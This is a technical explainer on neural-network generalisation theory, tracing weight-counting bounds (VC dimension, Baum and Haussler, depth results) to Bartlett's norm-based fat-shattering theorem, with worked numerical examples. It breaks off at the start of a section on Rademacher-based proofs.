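# Weight norms, network size and depth in the theory of neural-network generalisation

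## What does counting weights predict about learning, and why might their size matter instead?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples, such as labelled photographs. Users also want right answers on new photographs, which is called generalisation. Generalisation theory is the part of statistics and computer science concerned with predicting, before a network is tested, how well its performance on the training examples will carry over to new ones.

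In classical theory, a network with more weights can represent more functions, so it should need more examples to identify a good one. This prediction does not hold very well in practice. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, observe that very large networks generalise far better than traditional theories can explain, and they still list the reasons among the field's central open questions.

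A rival idea is that the size of the weights matters more than their number. The usual measure is a norm, a single number for the overall size of a list or table of weights. Peter Bartlett proved a theorem of this kind for neural networks in 1996, and the idea has since grown into three separate claims: that a limit on norms can replace a limit on a network's width, that it can replace a limit on depth, and that norms explain how networks behave in ordinary training. One can accept the claim about width and reject the one about ordinary training.

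### Training error, true error and the gap

Assume that a learner receives m labelled examples drawn independently from a fixed, unknown probability distribution. The training error of a function is the fraction of these examples it labels incorrectly, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. We can compute the training error but not the true error, so the task is to bound the gap.

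If a function is chosen before seeing the data, its training error is an average of m independent yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that its error on new data exceeds its training error by less than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.2 percentage points. This guarantee doesn't directly cover a trained function, because, as Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a trained function depends on the data. Training picked it because it did well on these m examples, so its training error tends to be lower than its error on new data.

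The usual way round this is to ignore how training works and consider every function the learner could output. This set is called the hypothesis class, and could be, for example, all networks of one shape. Uniform convergence means that the gap is small for every function in the class at once, so it is also small for whichever function training picks.

If a class contains K functions, the probability that at least one has a large gap is at most the sum of the K individual probabilities. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's gap stays below √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). If a network has W weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2 to the power 32W such networks, so ln K is about 22W. With W = 100,000, the bound does not fall below 100% until m passes 1.1 million. This is the crudest form of weight-counting, and most of the classical theory that follows refines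 it.

Some vocabulary for the networks themselves. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation. A threshold unit outputs one value if the sum is positive and another if it is not. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most common choice today, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Leaving out the constants, the whole network computes

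f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ( … σ(W₁x) … )),

where x is an input with n coordinates and Wⱼ is the matrix of weights in layer j. The depth L is the number of weight layers, the width h is the number of units in a layer, and the size W is the total number of weights. A network with 1,000 inputs, one layer of 100 units in the middle (a "hidden" layer) and a single output has depth 2, width 100 and about 100,000 weights, nearly all of them between the input and the hidden layer.

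### The VC dimension and Baum and Haussler's answer

Mathematically, weights are real numbers, so a network of any shape has infinitely many possible settings and ln K is useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a class of functions can label a set of points. With two labels, there are 2^m ways to label m points. A class shatters the points if it contains a function for every one of these labellings. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

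For example, straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. If three points do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate them into two classes however they are labelled, but no set of four points has this property. In general, a single threshold unit with n inputs has VC dimension n + 1, which is also its number of weights, counting the threshold.

Norbert Sauer proved that a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways once m exceeds d, where e is about 2.718. Up to d points, each new point may double the number of possible labellings, but beyond that the number grows at most as a power of m. The argument for finite classes therefore extends to any class with finite VC dimension, with roughly d ln m in place of ln K, and Hardt and Recht give the resulting bound on the gap as √((d ln m + ln(1/δ))/m). If a class shatters the training set, it contains a function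 with zero training error whatever the labels are, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the function will do well on new data.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, bounded the VC dimension of networks of threshold units. By Sauer's theorem, a unit with Wᵢ weights can label m points in at most (em/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ ways. Working from input to output, each choice of labels fixes what the later units receive, so the number of labellings for the whole network is at most the product of these terms. For a network with U units and W weights in total, that product is at most (emU/W)^W, the value it takes when the weights are spread evenly. When m = 2W log₂(eU), this bound is smaller than 2^m, so the network cannot produce every labelling of m points. Its VC dimension is therefore below 2W log₂(eU), which is the number of weights times a logarithmic factor.

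From this they derived a sample size. Let ε be the error one is prepared to tolerate. If

m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32U/ε)

and the network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training examples right, then it will almost certainly get at least 1 − ε of future examples right. The result holds for any training method and any source of examples.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed to train networks with one fully connected hidden layer. Such a network, with n inputs and h hidden threshold units, has a VC dimension of at least 2⌊h/2⌋n, which is close to W for large networks. It follows that for any learning method that uses fewer than about W/(32ε) examples, there is a distribution of examples on which the method has at least a 1% chance of returning a network with error above ε, even though some setting of the weights would classify every example correctly.

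For the network above, with 100,000 weights and a target error of 0.1, both bounds come to W/ε, or one million examples, if we ignore constants and logarithms. That is ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that the engineer Bernard Widrow had also suggested and that Baum and Haussler thought worked fairly well in practice. The full bounds give about 330 million examples as sufficient and about 31,000 as necessary, which differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Baum and Haussler called the constants crude and expected the real ones to be closer to 1.

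Another result in their article is that if training leaves most weights at exactly zero, the W in the sample size can be the number of non-zero weights rather than the number of connections in the diagram. The logarithm becomes larger, and the sample size still depends on how many weights are counted rather than on their size.

### How depth enters

Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, showed that the logarithm in Baum and Haussler's bound is necessary for threshold networks of depth 3 or more. Many people had guessed that the VC dimension was simply proportional to W, since it is hard to see how a network could have more capacity than all its units added together. In Maass's construction, each weight is a whole number between 1 and k, so it stores about log₂ k bits, and the network uses a constant fraction of those bits to choose the labels. With at most 17k² connections,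 it shatters k² log₂ k points. With these constants, the VC dimension exceeds the number of weights only when the network has hundreds of billions of them, so the result concerns rates of growth and has little practical bearing. The order W log W therefore cannot be improved for threshold networks, and adding layers beyond the third does not change it.

Continuous activations do change it. A threshold unit passes on one bit, while a sigmoid unit, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or a ReLU passes on a real number, which can carry much more. In *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, Koiran and Sontag store information in k weights, each a binary fraction with k digits. Given a pair of numbers (i, j) as input, their network selects the jth weight and reads off its ith digit. There are k² pairs and the digits can be chosen freely, so the network can give the k² inputs any labels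 at all, using a number of weights proportional to k. The VC dimension is therefore of order W² rather than W log W. They first built this network from a mixture of threshold and linear units and then showed that ordinary sigmoid units can imitate both.

Reading off the digits takes a long chain of layers, one step per digit, so the VC dimension depends on depth. *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998) showed that the VC dimension of a network with W weights stays at order W log W if the number of layers is fixed, and reaches order W² only if the number of layers can grow without limit. For networks of piecewise-linear units, including ReLU networks, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) showed that the largest VC dimension with W weights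 and L layers lies, up to constants, between the nearly matching bounds WL log(W/L) and WL log W.

For a fixed number of weights, the VC dimension of a ReLU network can grow roughly in proportion to its depth, so a network with 20 layers can have roughly ten times the VC dimension of one with 2. The upper bound also depends on where the weights sit, because it counts a weight in the first layer about L times, where L is the number of layers, and a weight in the last layer once.

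Modern networks are deep and often have many more weights than training examples, and both properties raise their VC dimension. Once the VC dimension exceeds m, the number of training examples, the bound on the error rate is 100% or more. Such a bound is called vacuous because it excludes nothing. A better proof would not fix this by lowering the estimate of the VC dimension, because ordinary networks can fit even random labels on their training sets.

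Baum and Haussler's lower bound leaves room for another account because it concerns only the worst possible source. It shows that for any learning method with too few examples, some source exists on which the method fails, but photographs and sentences need not resemble that source. The constructions that give networks a high VC dimension also need very particular weights. Some need weights with as many binary digits of precision as there are layers to read them, and others, in which sigmoid units imitate thresholds, need very large weights. The VC dimension does not reflect these requirements, because it is calculated for a whole class that includes both networks with tiny weights and networks with enormous ones.

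The number of weights, W, can be a poor measure of a network's capacity. Anthony and Bartlett, in *The Dimensions of Neural Networks*, a chapter of their 1999 textbook, give the example of a network whose activation is the identity, so that each unit outputs its weighted sum. Such a network computes a linear combination of its n inputs. Adding a million weights in extra layers doesn't change this, so the network's capacity does not increase.

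### The size of the weights in a linear predictor

The simplest network for illustrating norms is the linear predictor, f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, which has one layer and one output. The l1 norm of the weight vector w is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For w = (3, −4), the l1 norm is 7 and the l2 norm is 5. Neither norm is determined by the number of entries. A vector with a million entries of 0.001 each has l2 norm 1, less than that of (3, −4), though its l1 norm is 1,000.

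To connect a norm with the generalisation gap one needs a measure of capacity that can register the size of the weights, and the standard one is Rademacher complexity. Bandeira and colleagues motivate it with a thought experiment. Split the m examples at random into two halves and pretend that one is the training set and the other the test set. For a given function, the difference between the two error rates is (2/m) Σ sᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 if the function gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise, and the sign sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the half. If some function in the class can make this sum large for a typical random split, then a low error on one half means little for the other. So the definition takes random signs and asks for the best match:

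Rademacher complexity = E [ max over f in the class of (1/m) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where E is the average over all choices of signs. A class with one function in it has complexity zero, because random signs cancel on average. A class that contains every function with values +1 and −1 has complexity 1, the largest possible for such values.

The theorem that makes this useful holds for functions with values between 0 and 1, such as the errors of a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

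true average ≤ average on the sample + 2 × complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

with the complexity itself averaged over samples. The proof has three steps. Exchanging one example moves the worst gap in the class by at most 1/m, and this forces the worst gap to stay close to its mean. Next, one replaces the unknown true average by the average on a second, imaginary sample from the same source. The two samples are interchangeable, so swapping their ith members changes nothing on average, and each swap flips a sign. That is where the random signs come from, and the factor of 2 is there because there are two samples. The argument is now about as secure as mathematics gets: Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, had the proof-checking program Lean verify it step by step, along with the linear bound that comes next.

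Consider all linear predictors whose weight vector has l2 norm at most M, and inputs of l2 norm at most B. Because f(x) is linear in w, the sum inside the definition collapses into a single product:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ (w·xᵢ) = (1/m) w·(Σ sᵢxᵢ).

The best w points in the same direction as the vector Σ sᵢxᵢ and has the full length M, so the maximum is (M/m) ‖Σ sᵢxᵢ‖₂. What remains is the average length of a sum of vectors with random signs. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. In the squared length, every cross term sᵢsⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) averages to zero, since the signs are independent. Only the squares ‖xᵢ‖² survive, m of them, each at most B². Hence

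complexity ≤ (M/m) √(mB²) = MB/√m.

The input dimension n does not appear in the answer or in any step of the derivation. Similarly, a random walk of m steps, each of length at most B and taken forward or backward at random, typically ends within about B√m of its start, whether in the plane or in a million dimensions.

If M = 10, B = 1 and m = 10,000, the complexity is at most MB/√m = 0.1, whether there are ten inputs or a million. The VC bound, by contrast, grows with the number of inputs n, because a linear predictor without a constant term has VC dimension n. Its leading term, √(n ln m/m), is also about 0.1 for n = 10, so the two bounds roughly agree. For n = 1,000,000 it is about 30, which is useless as a bound on an error rate, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, take the linear result as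 a model for the kind of bound they would like to prove for networks, one that depends on norms but not on the architecture.

The bound above can still grow with dimension through B. If every one of the n input coordinates is +1 or −1, the l2 norm of an input is √n, so with a million coordinates B is 1,000 and the bound becomes 100. The bound is therefore independent of dimension only for a fixed limit on the length of the inputs. The choice of norm also matters. If A instead limits the l1 norm of the weights and B bounds the largest single coordinate of an input, the complexity is at most AB √(2 ln(2n)/m), which Sonoda and colleagues also verified. The best weight vector now puts all its weight on one coordinate, which leaves 2n signed coordinates to choose from and is why the bound contains ln(2n). Going from ten inputs to a million raises this bound by a factor of 2.2. For the inputs with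 a million coordinates of +1 or −1, A = 10 and m = 10,000 give about 0.54.

These results can't be improved much. In *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) proved lower bounds for linear predictors under every lp norm, including l1 and l2, that match the upper bounds in their dependence on m and n.

### Why a norm needs a margin

So far the outputs have been real numbers. A classifier keeps only the sign of w·x, and for classifiers the argument seems to fail. Doubling every weight doubles each output but changes no sign, so every label stays the same. A limit on the norm therefore does not restrict the set of classifiers. The set with norm at most 10 is the same as the set with norm at most 20, or at most 0.001, and its VC dimension is n in every case.

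The way out is to ask for more than the right sign. The margin of a network on an example is the amount by which its output for the right label exceeds its output for the best wrong one. For a single output and labels y of +1 and −1, the usual convention is y·f(x). It is positive when the label is right and large when the label is right with room to spare. Now choose a level γ and score each training example on a sliding scale: a full error if the margin is zero or negative, no error if it is above γ, and proportionally in between. This ramp overstates the number of mistakes, so a bound on its average is also a bound on the error rate. It also changes gradually, at a rate of at most 1/γ, and a lemma of Michel Talagrand's shows that feeding the outputs of a class through such a function multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most 1/γ. Put together, with γ fixed in advance, this gives the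 theorem in Bandeira and colleagues' textbook. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier with norm at most M satisfies

true error ≤ average ramp score on the training set + 2MB/(γ√m) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Assume again that M = 10, B = 1 and m = 10,000, with δ = 0.05. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, the ramp score is zero. For γ = 1 the bound is then 0.20 + 0.04, so the true error is at most 24%. For γ = 5 the bound is 8%. For γ = 0.1 the middle term alone is 2, so the bound is vacuous. In practice, raising γ shrinks the middle term but usually leaves more training examples short of the margin, which raises the ramp score.

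The doubling trick no longer works here, because doubling the weights doubles both M and all the margins, leaving M/γ unchanged. Scaling the weights can produce any norm or any margin, so only their ratio is meaningful. For linear classifiers, γ divided by the norm of w is the distance from the dividing plane within which no training example lies. Support vector machines, a popular kind of linear classifier, maximise this distance by holding the margin at 1 and looking for the weight vector of smallest norm. The bound applies even when they work in a space with infinitely many dimensions, because it depends on the norm in that space and the length of the inputs, not on the number of dimensions.

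Hardt and Recht derive the same ratio without using Rademacher complexity or any other measure of the richness of a class. They add a penalty on the squared l2 norm to the training objective and show that replacing one training example can then change the learned weights only slightly. An algorithm with this property, which they call stability, has a small generalisation gap. If some weight vector of norm 1 separates the data with margin γ, the expected error is of order B/(γ√m), as in the formula above with M = 1.

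Norm-based bounds do not contradict the lower bounds on sample size. Suppose the inputs are the n unit vectors that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and the labels are arbitrary. A margin of 1 on all of them requires every weight to be at least 1 in absolute value, so the norm is at least √n. The middle term is then at least 2√(n/m), which is below 1 only when m exceeds 4n. For data like this, the norm-based bound requires a sample size proportional to n, just as counting weights does. Norms do better only when some classifier has a small ratio of norm to margin, which depends on the data.

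A network with hidden layers is not linear in its weights, so the short argument above does not carry over directly. The VC dimension cannot replace it, because it depends only on the signs of the outputs. In 1996 Bartlett instead analysed networks using the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way with a margin of at least γ.

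## What did Bartlett's 1997 paper prove?

Bartlett's theorem bounds the error on new data for networks in which the incoming weights of every unit have l1 norm at most A. The error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. That term has the number of layers in an exponent but does not depend on the number of units or weights.

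Bartlett presented the theorem in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* at the NIPS conference in Denver in December 1996. A technical report with the full proofs came out the same year. MIT Press printed the proceedings in 1997, so citations vary between Bartlett (1996) and Bartlett (1997). The report became a journal article, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, in March 1998.

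The conference title ends with "than the size of the network", where size means the number of weights, as it did in Baum and Haussler's title. The abstract likewise contrasts the size of the weights with "the number of weights". Size does not mean depth here, and the theorem gives no reason to think that depth is harmless to generalisation when the weights are small.

### Margins before 1996

The idea of judging a classifier by how far its outputs lie from the boundary, as well as by its mistakes, goes back to Vapnik. In a 1982 book he applied it to linear classifiers and bounded the errors on a given test sample, using the outputs on both that sample and the training data. John Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony extended this to unseen examples, using only the training outputs. They then extended it to more general classes of functions, in work published in a journal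 as *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998). According to Bartlett, this last extension applied when some function in the class made no errors on the training set.

Before Bartlett, Gurvits and Koiran (1995), in *Approximation and learning of convex superpositions*, had already removed width from a bound for one class of networks. They showed that two-layer networks with n inputs, threshold hidden units and a limit A on the l1 norm of the output weights have a fat-shattering dimension at most of order A²n²/γ², up to a logarithm, for any number of hidden units. Bartlett reduced n² to n in this case, which is a factor of 1,000 for a network with 1,000 inputs. He also extended the result to any fixed number of layers and allowed for errors on the training set.

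### The fat-shattering dimension

Take a class of functions with real-valued outputs and a set of d input points. The class γ-shatters the points if one can fix a reference level rᵢ for each point such that, for each of the 2^d ways to mark the points "high" or "low", some function in the class satisfies

f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ at every high point and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ at every low point.

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced it in 1994, according to Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 textbook *Neural Network Learning*, though Andrey Kolmogorov had used closely related quantities in approximation theory. A set shattered at one scale is also shattered at every smaller scale, so fat(γ) never increases as γ grows.

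Like the margin, the fat-shattering dimension is only useful with a limit on the scale of the functions. Linear predictors with unlimited weights have fat(γ) = n at every γ, because scaling up the weights can make any small clearance exceed γ. If the l2 norm of the weights is at most M and that of the input vector is at most B, then fat(γ) is at most (MB/γ)², whatever the value of n. Dividing this bound by m and taking the square root gives MB/(γ√m), the same quantity as in the Rademacher argument for linear classifiers.

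The two dimensions can differ greatly for two-layer networks of unlimited width. Consider networks with one input, any number of hidden threshold units, and an output equal to a weighted sum of the hidden units, where the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most A. Each hidden unit adds a step to the graph of the function, with height equal to the absolute value of the unit's output weight. Such a network can give m points on a line any labels by placing a step wherever the label changes, alternately up and down across zero. The steps can be arbitrarily small, so their total height can stay below A for any m. These networks can therefore label any number of points in every way, which means their VC dimension is infinite.

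If each value must lie at least γ above or below a common level, each change from low to high or back needs steps with a total height of at least 2γ. The heights add up to at most A, so there can be at most A/(2γ) changes, and the class can γ-shatter at most 1 + A/(2γ) points. With A = 10, this bound is 6 points at γ = 1 and 501 points at γ = 0.01. The bound is finite for every γ > 0 but grows without bound as γ goes to zero.

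Anthony and Bartlett prove the general version, for all functions on an interval whose total rise and fall is at most V. If the reference levels differ from point to point, an alternating function might rise and fall less by following the levels. The function with the opposite pattern must then move against them, and one of the two must rise and fall by at least 2γ per step on average. So the limit is still 1 + V/(2γ).

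### From the fat-shattering dimension to the error rate

Bartlett's Theorem 1 applies to any class of real-valued functions used for two-way classification. Fix γ between 0 and 1 and let d = fat(γ/16). With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in the class satisfies

true error < (share of training examples with margin below γ) + ε,

where ε² = (2/m) [ d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ) ].

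Theorem 1 has the same form as the VC bound, except that the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension, and an example that the network labels correctly but with too little margin counts as an error. Bartlett notes that if a learner uses only the proportion of mistakes on the training set, there are data sources for which the VC bound cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors, so any larger improvement has to come from the extra information in the size of the outputs. He also gives a lower bound showing that, for the classes he considers, Theorem 1 cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors either.

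The constants are large, though. If d = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, then ε is about 0.26, so even a class that can shatter no more than one point would need more than 10,000 examples for a useful guarantee.

Networks of the period usually learned by minimising squared error, with +1 and −1 as the target outputs. An output with a margin below γ, meaning that it has the wrong sign or a magnitude below γ, is at least 1 − γ from its target and adds at least (1 − γ)² to the squared error. So if the average squared error on the training set is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have a margin below 0.5. A small squared error therefore implies that the first term of the bound is small.

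Having to choose γ before seeing the data is a little awkward, because the best choice depends on the outputs. The full version of the paper has a statement that holds for all γ at once. Anthony and Bartlett give the method, which is to split the possible values of γ into intervals that shrink geometrically towards zero and assign each interval a geometrically shrinking part of the failure probability δ. This introduces only a logarithmic factor.

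The proof of Theorem 1 first clips the network's outputs, replacing every output above γ by γ and every output below −γ by −γ. A training example with a margin of at least γ then has a clipped output of exactly γ times its label. The proof has to distinguish this case from that of a new example that the network mislabels, whose clipped output is at least γ away from γ times its label.

The proof then adds a second, imaginary sample, as in the Rademacher argument, giving 2m points in total. We can choose a finite list of functions, called a cover, such that every clipped function in the class is within γ/2 of some function on the list at all 2m points. This tolerance is small enough to keep the two cases apart, so we only need to control the functions on the list. If the list has K functions, the previous section's argument for a finite class gives a gap of order √(ln K/m).

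The last step is to bound K. Noga Alon and colleagues had proved a version of Sauer's theorem that uses the fat-shattering dimension instead of the VC dimension, and it bounds ln K by a term of order d (ln m)². The two logarithms in the formula for ε come from this bound. Clipping helps here too, because the theorem requires functions with a limited range.

### Replacing a wide layer by a short list of units

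Applying Theorem 1 to networks requires a bound on their fat-shattering dimension. The VC bounds could not help, because they grow with the number of weights. Bartlett's Theorem 2 gives a bound that does not depend on the number of weights, and its proof uses a lemma about averages.

Let G be a set of functions of length at most b, where a function's length is its root-mean-square value over the training inputs. If f is a weighted average of any number of functions in G, then for every positive whole number k, there are k functions in G, possibly with repeats, whose unweighted average is within b/√k of f. Barron (1993) gives a short proof in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* and credits the lemma to Bernard Maurey.

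The proof is a sampling argument. The weights in a weighted average are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can be used as probabilities for drawing k functions independently from G. The expected value of the average of these k functions is f. The expected squared distance between that average and f is 1/k times the variance of a single draw, which is at most b². At least one possible draw must have a squared distance no larger than the expected value, so a suitable set of k functions exists. The proof doesn't identify these functions, but Bartlett only needs them to exist.

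Barron had used the lemma to ask how many hidden units a network needs. For functions that satisfy a smoothness condition, he showed that one hidden layer of k sigmoid units achieves a squared error of order 1/k, whatever the number of inputs n. Methods that combine k fixed functions can do no better than order k^(−2/n) on the same class. Bartlett instead used the lemma to replace a network of any width with a narrow one, so that he could count the possibilities.

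Suppose that a hidden layer has a million units with outputs between −1 and 1, and that the output weights have l1 norm at most A = 10. The network's output is then a weighted average of functions of the form +10 or −10 times a hidden unit, with any leftover weight on the zero function, so b = 10. A list of k = (10/0.5)² = 400 hidden units, each with output weight +0.025 or −0.025, is enough to approximate the network's output on the training inputs with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.5. With a billion hidden units and the same A, 400 is still enough.

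This step removes the proof's dependence on width. Suppose that N functions are enough to approximate everything a single hidden unit can compute on the training inputs. Then there are about N^k averages of k of these functions, and they approximate every network up to the chosen tolerance. The logarithm of that number is k ln N, with k of order A²/γ². Choosing a function separately for each of h hidden units would have given h ln N, which grows without limit as the layer gets wider.

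To return from covers to the fat-shattering dimension, Bartlett used a converse result: a class that shatters many points with room to spare cannot have a small cover. Comparing the two bounds gives Theorem 2. Let F be a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that contains the zero function and the negative of each of its members. Let H be the class of all sums Σ wᵢfᵢ, with any number of terms from F and with Σ|wᵢ| ≤ A. Then, up to a constant and a logarithm,

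fat_H(γ) ≤ (A²/γ²) · fat_F(γ/(32A)).

The factor A²/γ² is the number k from Maurey's lemma. The scale on the right is smaller because errors in the individual functions can grow by a factor of up to A when the network sums them.

### What each layer adds

Theorem 2 applies to one layer at a time, so applying it repeatedly covers a deep network. The starting point is the class of n functions that each return one coordinate of the input. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d different functions, so the fat-shattering dimension of this class is at most log₂ n at every scale. The input dimension n enters the argument only at this step.

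Each unit in the bottom layer computes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, with weights whose l1 norm is at most A. If every coordinate lies between −B and B, Theorem 2 gives the class of such sums a dimension of order B²A² (log n)/γ². Bartlett assumes that the activation is bounded and has a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply it can rise or fall. Applying such an activation changes the dimension by at most a constant factor.

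For two layers, apply the theorem again. It multiplies by A²/γ² and evaluates the layer below at the scale γ/A instead of γ. The dimension of that layer grows as 1/γ², so the finer scale contributes another A². The result is

fat(γ) of order B²A⁶ (log n)/γ⁴,

which is Corollary 3 in the paper. A third layer multiplies by A²/γ² again, and the finer scale now contributes A⁴, which makes A¹² in total. Each new layer adds a larger power of A than the one before, because the dimension of the layers beneath it is more sensitive to scale. In a network with L layers the exponent of A is 2 + 4 + … + 2L = L(L + 1). Corollary 4 states the general result:

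fat(γ) of order B²(cA)^(L(L+1)) (log n)/γ^(2L),

where c is a constant that depends on the activation. Putting this into Theorem 1 and taking the square root gives a complexity term of order

(B/γ^L) · (cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √((log n)/m),

ignoring logarithms of m and A. For two layers the journal version gives the rate as A³√((log n)/m), so doubling the weights multiplies the required number of examples by 64.

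Both corollaries have a second form that does not limit the inputs or the bottom layer's weights. The units in that layer can then apply the activation to any linear function of their inputs, and their dimension is of order n instead of log n. For two layers the bound becomes A²n/γ², which is the improvement on Gurvits and Koiran's result. For L layers it is n(cA)^(L(L−1))/γ^(2(L−1)).

If A and γ are fixed, this is proportional to n, like the VC dimension of a single linear unit. In Bartlett's interpretation, small weights keep sigmoid units in the nearly straight middle part of their curve, so the whole network behaves much like a linear function. Anthony and Bartlett point out that when the bottom layer also has small weights, the dimension can be smaller than that of a linear unit with unrestricted weights, because log n replaces n.

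The theorem covers the ordinary sigmoid but not the ReLU, whose output has no upper bound. Connections may skip layers, but the network must have a single output unit. The limit A applies to each unit separately, so a layer may contain any number of units.

### Worked numbers for depth

Take n = 1,000 inputs, B = 1, a complexity term of 0.1 and cA = 2. Let γ be 1, which is the most favourable value because Theorem 1 requires γ to lie below 1. Ignoring constants and all logarithms except ln n, the number of examples needed is (cA)^(L(L+1)) · ln n / 0.01:

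| Layers L | Factor (cA)^(L(L+1)/2) | Examples needed | Weights above which the norm bound is the smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 44,000 | 440 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.8 million | 28,000 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 720 million | 7.2 million |
| 5 | 32,768 | 740 billion | 7.4 billion |

The last column compares the result with a bound based on the number of weights, W. Anthony and Bartlett also prove that, for networks of the same kind with fixed depth, the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order W times a logarithm, with A appearing only inside the logarithm. Both bounds hold, so one can use the smaller. With two layers, the norm bound is smaller even for a network with one hidden unit, since 1,000 inputs already give that unit 1,000 weights. With five layers, it is smaller only for networks with more than about seven billion weights.

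The value cA = 2 is also quite restrictive. In Anthony and Bartlett's version of the proof, c is twice the Lipschitz constant of the activation. If the activation has a slope of at most 1, then c = 2 and A = 1, so a unit with 1,000 inputs can have weights averaging at most 0.001 in absolute value. With A = 2, the five-layer factor would be 4 to the power 15, about a billion, instead of 32,768. A cannot be made arbitrarily small to reduce this factor, because their theorem requires cA to be at least 1. Halving the margin γ also multiplies the number of examples needed by 16 for two layers and by 1,024 for five.

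All these figures are far too low to be guarantees, because they leave out the constants. Theorem 1 evaluates the fat-shattering dimension at γ/16, and for two layers the dimension grows as 1/γ⁴, so this alone multiplies the number of examples by 65,536, from 44,000 to about 3 billion. *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, a later paper with tighter bounds for linear classifiers, describes the constants in the early margin bounds as "1000 or unstated", compared with 9 or 18 in its own bounds.

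The theorem is best understood as describing how the bound grows. The bound stays the same as the network gets wider but gets much worse with every added layer. Part of this dependence on depth comes from the method of proof, and *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* later reduced the exponent L(L+1)/2 to L.

### What Bartlett concluded

Bartlett wrote in the abstract that his results "may explain" why neural networks generalise, particularly when there are far fewer training examples than weights. He argued that if networks with many units turn out in practice to have small weights and a small squared error on the training set, then the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than their number. The conference paper has no experiments, so it does not show that trained networks meet this condition.

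Bartlett also took the theorem to support two common training techniques, weight decay and early stopping. One version of the theorem holds for every value of A at once, so one can look for the network that minimises the whole bound, which is the training error at margin γ plus a penalty that increases with A. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, minimises a similar sum, but it penalises the squares of all the weights together, while the theorem concerns the l1 norm at each unit. Anthony and Bartlett call the two "qualitatively similar". Early stopping starts with weights near zero and ends training after only a few steps, so the weights cannot grow large.

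Anthony and Bartlett warn that the network that minimises the bound need not have the smallest error, because the bounds are tight for some data sources but may be loose for the problem at hand. They also do not claim that measuring weights is always better than counting them, since either approach can give the smaller error in some situations. The bound based on counting uses only ordinary training mistakes, while the norm-based bound also includes examples with a small margin.

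*Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions on the data, a two-layer network with non-negative output weights that fits enough training examples well must have output weights with a small l1 norm, whatever its width or training method. Positive contributions cannot cancel, so large output weights would produce outputs far above the labels. Combining this result with Bartlett's fat-shattering bound gives a guarantee for predicting real-valued labels. The guarantee requires on the order of n(ln n)² examples for threshold units, and for sigmoid units if their incoming weights are not extremely large. For ReLU units, the proof first replaces the activation with one that levels off at 1, which raises the requirement to order n⁶(ln n)³.

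The argument fails when output weights can have either sign. We can add two identical hidden units, with output weights ν and −ν, to any network that fits the data. They cancel, so every prediction stays the same, but the l1 norm of the output weights rises by 2ν. Since ν can be arbitrarily large, a good fit to the training data does not bound the norm.

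## Which norms make width drop out of the bound?

Bartlett's theorem assumes that each unit's incoming weights have l1 norm at most A, so it does not cover weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. By 2015 other researchers had proved Bartlett's result more simply and worked out which limits on the weights remove width from the bound for ReLU networks.

### Random signs instead of covers

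The powers of A accumulate in Bartlett's proof because each new layer requires approximating the layers below it at a finer scale. Rademacher complexity, the average best match between the functions in a class and random plus and minus signs, does not depend on a scale, so adding a layer multiplies it by a fixed factor.

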